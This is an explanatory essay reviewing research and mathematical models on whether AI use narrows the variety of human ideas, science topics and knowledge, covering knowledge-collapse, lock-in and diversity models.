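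These results are mostly about older types of AI, such as programs that classify images, and much less about chatbots. They also don't show that the range of topics studied across all of science has shrunk by 4.63%. The AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their usual work, science could cover as wide a range as before. The range would shrink only if the AI work replaced research on neglected topics. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI.

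Studies of the chatbot years are more reassuring. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell, but the decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Papers in biology and medicine seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because journals were including more standard statements on things like licensing and author contributions. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

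*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found signs of more exploration. The study followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, and papers in the major fields were spread more evenly across topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more, but they already explored more before chatbots were common. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that scientists who write with language models cite a wider range of earlier work.

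These findings can all be true. Using AI to analyse data may draw scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, while using a chatbot to read unfamiliar papers may make it easier to change fields. AI-based papers can also be narrower than others without changing the average across all papers much.

### From similar texts to similar minds

The strongest claims about homogenization concern how people think. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the evidence on style, perspective and reasoning.

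The best evidence that AI makes people more alike is about writing style. When people write with language models, their texts contain fewer clues to their personality and background, and the review reports that writing on Reddit has also become less varied. This can matter even if nobody's opinions change. For example, a university may learn less about applicants from their essays.

The evidence on perspective is more mixed. In one experiment that Sourati and colleagues describe, Indians who used AI to write about subjects such as food wrote more like Americans and included fewer details particular to their region. Their essays changed, but the writers may still think about their food as they did before.

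Experiments with biased writing assistants changed people's stated opinions, but a group's opinions can change without becoming more alike. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, they differ as much as they did before. In the social media experiment, only a minority of those who wrote alone thought social media was good for society, so the assistant that favoured social media brought the group closer to an even split. Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs do reduce variety, in a way few people would regret, by moving believers towards what most other people already think.

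*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw. That would affect more than wording, but it wouldn't show that AI makes scientists think alike, because the new conclusions could be either more or less varied than the old ones.

Evidence about reasoning is the weakest. People do reason in different ways. For example, Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by how they lived together, while European-American children tended to group them by biological type. Sourati and colleagues worry that, because models explain everything in explicit steps, people will come to see this as the only correct way to think. But most of their evidence concerns how models reason or what people produce while using them, and they list the long-term effects on people's reasoning as an open question.

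Taking the tool away is one way to tell whether AI has changed how people think or only the texts they produce with it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 students, who listed creative uses for everyday objects on seven consecutive days. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days, and again a month later.

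Students who used ChatGPT did better while they had it, then lost most of their advantage. But a month later, their answers were more alike than those of students who had never used it, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. On the first day, the two groups' averages had been almost the same.

If this result is right, five short sessions had a lasting effect on which ideas came to mind. I would want to see it repeated before believing that. Each group had only about thirty people, the last test used a single object (a sponge), and a few students with similar lists could account for much of the difference. The seventh-day results were also inconsistent, because the ChatGPT group's answers were slightly more similar on one measure but no less spread out on another.

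### When does a group need variety?

Variety isn't always valuable. If a hundred people multiply 83 by 97, they should all get the same answer. The usual argument for variety is that people who approach a problem differently get stuck in different places.

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page illustrated this in 2004 with a computer model. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value. A problem solver looks for the highest value, but can only jump ahead by three set distances, such as 2, 5 and 9 points. It stops when none of its jumps leads to a higher value. In a group, another solver then takes over, and one that can jump 7 points may be able to continue. Hong and Page found that a group of ten randomly chosen solvers usually did better than a group of the ten best. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so where one got stuck, the others often did too.

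The model does not prove that diversity matters more than ability, though many people have cited it as proof. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the accompanying theorem had little mathematical content and gave no support to claims about real teams. The philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that skill hardly exists in the model, because the values are random and a solver that does well on one ring has little advantage on the next. When they made the values vary more smoothly, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of the best solvers often won. The model also assumes that everyone can see which of two points is higher. If they couldn't, a varied group might find the best answer and fail to recognise it.

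The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how variety can also stop a group from giving up on a good idea too soon. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures half of patients but don't know that a new one cures 60%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has about a 17% chance of curing fewer than half. If every hospital hears of such a result and abandons the new treatment, nobody will collect the evidence that would show they were wrong. If three hospitals run their own ten-patient trials before hearing from each other, the chance that all three get a result that bad is less than 0.5%. A single trial of the same thirty patients would have a 10% chance of a misleading result.

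In Zollman's models, scientists who shared all their results reached agreement faster but were more likely to agree on the worse option. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when there are few scientists, little data and only a small difference between the options. On easier problems, sharing everything is better.

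A chatbot could have a similar effect to sharing everything too early. If thousands of researchers ask which approach looks promising and get the same answer, they may never properly test some good approaches. Both models suggest that this would do the most harm on hard problems, where people can easily get stuck or be misled by early evidence.

### Keeping ideas varied

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new ways of asking for metaphors, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could have been chance, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

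Asking one model to imitate many people works less well. Dong and Yakura gave models the age, education, first language and other details of each participant in their experiment, then had the models write metaphors as that person. Every simulated group wrote less varied metaphors than every human group, including the people who had taken their ideas from AI. Making the models choose words more randomly increased variety up to a point. One weak model's variety kept rising beyond that, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

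Findings by Jiang and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues suggest that using several companies' models adds less variety than one might hope. Giving assistants different roles may add more, although *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) warns that extra assistants can also distract people.

The most promising remedy is for people to come up with their own ideas before using AI. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the metaphors of people who did this kept nearly all their variety. Sourati and colleagues cite another study in which people were less creative when they used a language model early on. Non-native speakers may also benefit from working with AI in their own language. Those who did produced the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI, but they chose which language to use, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

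Thinking before using AI doesn't fully prevent people's work from becoming more alike. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI, but the stories written with AI were still more alike than those written without it. Perhaps the plots stayed distinct while the prose converged, as with the polished explanations, but we can't tell from the similarity scores.

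Writers also have a reason to keep borrowing from AI. Readers in Dong and Yakura's study gave higher ratings to writers who had taken their metaphors from it, so borrowing can benefit each writer even as it makes the group's ideas more alike. Jo and Raghavan offered some people a bonus for good technique and others a bonus for being more original than their peers. In the larger of their two experiments, AI users rewarded for originality wrote significantly more varied texts, mainly by copying less of what the chatbot wrote. Their texts were slightly weaker in technique and still less varied than those of people working alone. People with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more and wrote more similar texts, so practice alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

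## What happens to human knowledge after many rounds of learning from machine text?

The longest experiment on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike followed its participants for about five weeks. Outside the laboratory, people publish what they wrote with AI, developers train new models on it, and more people learn from those models. A small loss of variety in each round could add up, or new ideas could make up for it. Nobody has been able to observe this cycle for long, so most of the research uses mathematical models.

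### Losing ideas and adding them

A very simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what matters. Let *V* be the number of different ideas in circulation on some subject. In each round, a share *r* of them survives, and people or machines add *e* new ones:

*V*(*n* + 1) = *rV*(*n*) + *e*

If 90% of ideas survive each round and nobody adds new ones, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) are left after ten rounds, and eventually almost none. If a fraction *r* survives each round and *e* new ideas are added, with *e* above zero, the number of ideas *V* settles at *e*/(1 − *r*), where the new ideas replace the ones lost.

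Chatbots could lower *r* by repeatedly recommending the same popular ideas, and could raise *e* by helping people find overlooked ones.

| Effect of AI | *r* | *e* | *V* settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| Fewer ideas survive | 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| More new ideas | 0.9 | 20 | 200 |
| Both | 0.8 | 20 | 100 |

The model gives every idea equal weight, though some are not worth keeping. It also treats *e* as fixed, but people make new ideas partly from old ones, so losing variety now could mean they add fewer ideas later.

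Training language models on their own output is a real case in which *e* is close to zero. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces an example from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each version of a small model on text from the version before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version continued with more about architecture. Nine generations later, the model was soon listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

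Developers usually slow this decline by adding machine text to human text rather than replacing the human text, according to *The Collapse of GPT* in Communications of the ACM. But human text can carry a machine's choices. Someone might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article about them unaided. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that AI-text detectors wouldn't flag the article, even though the list came from a model.

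### Cheap knowledge from the middle

In Peterson's own model, people can choose what they learn from. The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's sample from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples form a second curve, which represents public knowledge.

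People receive a larger reward for a sample that moves the public curve closer to the true one, so they have a reason to explore neglected areas. But they can estimate that reward only from the rewards for earlier samples.

Peterson measures the gap between the public curve *p* and the true curve *q* with the Hellinger distance:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = √(½ ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x*)

The distance between the curves is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For comparison, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time are about 0.32 apart. After nine generations, public knowledge is 0.09 from the truth if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are half price.

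The damage keeps growing because new generations replace old ones. Every ten rounds, new people assume that existing public knowledge is all there is to know, and the AI then cuts out the rarest parts of it. Without this turnover, people still lose rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep getting worse. They also lose less if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable.

The model's default AI is extremely narrow, leaving out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. When Peterson moves the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The 0.75 is an assumption, so how much the model should worry us depends on how narrow real AI systems are.

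If the model is right, rare subjects should fade first, and people should come to think they aren't worth looking up. Peterson offers some evidence of what language models leave out, from two small ones that each listed twenty languages 100 times. They named Italian 508 times, often repeating it within a list, and a sign language only once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. The comparison is a little unfair because there are many sign languages, and the language models are now very old. The test also doesn't show that anyone who read such lists forgot about sign languages.

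### Why learn what an AI can tell you?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider a different danger, that good AI advice will leave people with too little reason to learn. A gardener with sick tomatoes needs general knowledge about plants and specific knowledge about her garden. If she investigates, she learns about her soil and may also find something useful to other gardeners, though she gains nothing from helping them. If an AI tells her about her garden, she has less reason to investigate, and other gardeners miss what she might have found.

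The economists measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when the community's estimates are closer to the truth. It changes over time as follows:

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *L*(*t*)) + Σ²

*L* is what people's learning adds to shared knowledge. It grows with their effort and the number of people who share their findings. Σ² represents changes in the world that make old knowledge less accurate.

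Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and learning adds 5 to the stock of knowledge each period. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI permanently cuts the amount added to 2, the stock falls but settles at about 3.6, and knowledge vanishes only if learning keeps falling.

It can keep falling because the model assumes that knowing about your own situation is useless without general knowledge. As the common stock shrinks, investigating your own garden becomes less worthwhile. Each person chooses the effort *e* at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

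*e*^(α − 1) = *k* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*)

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and *k* is a constant. *G*(*X*) is the chance that general knowledge is accurate enough to use. *Y* is the precision of what the person knows about their own situation, including what the AI tells them, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision would help. Better AI raises *Y*, which lowers *g*(*Y*), so people make less effort.

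The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people change their effort when the reward for it changes. Here the elasticity is ε = 1/(α − 1). If the reward for a little more effort falls by 10%, people with an elasticity of 2 cut their effort by 19%, and people with an elasticity of 6 cut it by 47%.

Total collapse can become a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. When general knowledge is nearly gone, halving it means that maintaining it takes only about a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make falls only to about half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to about an eighth, and the decline continues.

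Below the threshold of 4, general knowledge always settles above zero, though more accurate AI lowers the level. Above the threshold, a moderately accurate AI leaves a community with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it had to begin with. If the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Welfare can rise at first as AI improves and then fall, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators might deliberately make the AI's advice less precise. Helping people pool what they learn is a more attractive remedy because it always raises welfare in the model.

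Nobody knows whether the elasticity is close to 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make this one of their main criticisms and expect people's response to AI to differ between fields. Most estimates of how working hours respond to wages are below 1, but people may give up learning more easily than paid work. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes everyone in a period is identical and generations don't overlap, and argues that adding overlap would change the results about collapse.

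The assumption that specific advice is useless without general knowledge also seems too strong. A gardener can save her tomatoes by following a chatbot's advice to water them regularly, even if she knows nothing about calcium. In the model she couldn't, because the AI provides only information about her garden, and general knowledge has to come from the community.

### Are people sharing less?

In the model, people contribute less to public knowledge where AI can solve their individual problems. Something like this has happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, people also read and write less on Wikipedia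 in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

These declines fit the model, but a count of questions on one website can't confirm it. Programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents, in which case they are still learning, though other people can't easily benefit. They might also spend the time they save on harder problems and share those solutions. Kallel and El Louadi think the central mechanism would fail if people systematically did this.

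### Hearing your own opinion back

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when people mistake an echo of their own beliefs for independent evidence. Suppose 100 people and an AI are estimating the length of a bridge, and each gets a new rough measurement every round. The AI learns from the people's beliefs, and they learn from the AI's. Their confidence changes in two ways:

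- each person's confidence = their own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's previous confidence
- the AI's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × the total of everyone's previous confidence

The λs measure trust. Nobody accounts for the AI's belief coming partly from their own, so they mistakenly count the same measurements repeatedly.

If both λs are 0.1, one unit of the AI's confidence adds 0.1 to each person's, and the AI then gets back 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 unit. If both are 0.2, it gets back 4 units, then 16, and so on. New measurements add much less than this, so the errors in the earliest ones never wash out. With *N* − 1 people, the group locks in to a wrong answer if

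(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Any length other than the exact one counts as wrong here, but the error might be small, since the average of 100 independent measurements is typically about ten times as accurate as a single one. Lock-in would do more harm if people shared a mistake from the start. The basic model also keeps trust fixed, whereas real people might trust the AI less after ordering steel for the bridge and finding that it didn't fit.

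Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each holding an opinion on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as a trusted expert, but it got its views only from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers told the models to defer to the expert, so this is weak evidence about people, who have other sources and sometimes refuse to change their minds.

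For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' own messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over about a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

They also checked whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, as it might if the new version had absorbed more of people's recent views. On their main measure, it turned downward at all three switches. But when they followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and the main measure was not one of them.

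Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Three dates are very few, and other things may have changed around the same time. The messages also show what people asked about, and those topics can become less varied while people's opinions differ as much as before. If lock-in occurs, people should become more confident without new evidence and harder to persuade with new evidence, but this study did not measure either change.

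*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways people could avoid such loops. In its models, an AI that pools people's beliefs can reliably improve learning only if it updates slowly enough. Several AIs trained on local or specialised data also do better than a single global one on at least one subject.

The other model concerns Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but copied information goes out of date when the world changes. Copying therefore spreads until it is no more beneficial than learning for oneself, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody could copy. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues found that the paradox persists when people can also learn from an AI that tracks the population's average belief. The paradox disappears if people who notice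 that a copied answer has failed can still work out the answer themselves.

### What if the machine makes discoveries?

Peterson's result depends on the assumption that AI adds no ideas of its own. In his model, AI offers a narrower range of what people could already find. If it offered samples from the tails, as Artiles and colleagues tried to do with overlooked research ideas, cheaper AI could bring public knowledge closer to the truth.

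Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar start from a similar assumption but drop it in an extension, which they consider most realistic for areas with reliable checks, such as games and formal proofs. If machines add an amount *M* to general knowledge in each period, the equation becomes

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *L*(*t*) + *M*) + Σ²

Knowledge can no longer fall to zero and stay there. In the earlier example, an *M* of 5 would keep the stock at 5 even if people contributed nothing. If *M* stays the same, more accurate personal advice still lowers the stock by discouraging learning. But the progress that has made AI better at giving advice has also made it better at making discoveries, so general knowledge could grow while people contribute less.

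In the equations, lock-in happens even though the AI gets new measurements too, because the feedback between people and the AI overwhelms them. Qiu and colleagues mention AI abilities that don't come from humans as a force against lock-in, but a steady supply of extra measurements wouldn't be enough. People would also have to give the AI's confidence less weight. A proof checker lets them do this, because they can believe a theorem it has verified regardless of how confident the AI was.

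The discoveries of 2026 show that *M* is well above zero in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A model in which AI only repeats what people know is therefore wrong for those fields. It may still be roughly right for subjects with no verifier. In those subjects, people could also accept a false discovery, which would make public knowledge worse.

A proof adds less to general knowledge if nobody understands it well enough to adapt its method. If AI also discourages students from learning the skills needed to understand such proofs, the number of known theorems could keep growing while fewer people could explain them. The models can't represent this because they treat general knowledge as a single quantity.

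### Machines as part of culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. In their account, culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, and machines now take part in all three.

Machines add variants by combining ideas from communities that rarely meet and by exploring more than people can. In the simple model of variety, these additions raise *e*. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, which would take a person playing three games a day about 4,500 years.

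Transmission could raise or lower *r*. A language model can help teach a language that few people still speak, but it may also write that language badly and spread the errors. Machines can preserve things people would forget, though Peterson would reply that stored knowledge is useless if no one thinks it's worth looking up.

Machines may also change which knowledge is worth passing on. People rely on short theories partly because nobody can remember all the data behind them. Machines can store and use the data directly, so Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that scientists may have less need to pass on theories for prediction, though they would still need them for understanding.

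Recommendation software selects which songs and articles people see, while people choose which chatbots to use and rate their answers. Those choices and ratings affect how developers train the next chatbots. If everyone uses a few similar models, culture could become more uniform. If each person has a chatbot that reinforces their own views, people could instead split into groups that barely understand each other.

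The account allows for both outcomes, so it is harder to test than the mathematical models. Its clearest prediction is that people will adopt ideas from machines and then develop them further. Go players, for example, copied the programs' moves and also began to find new ones themselves. The mathematicians who extended the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days may be another example, though models helped them.

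Researchers have records of professional Go games from long before Go programs existed. They have no comparable record of most ideas, and as people write more with AI, it gets harder to tell which ideas came from a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore describe measuring machines' influence on culture as an open problem.
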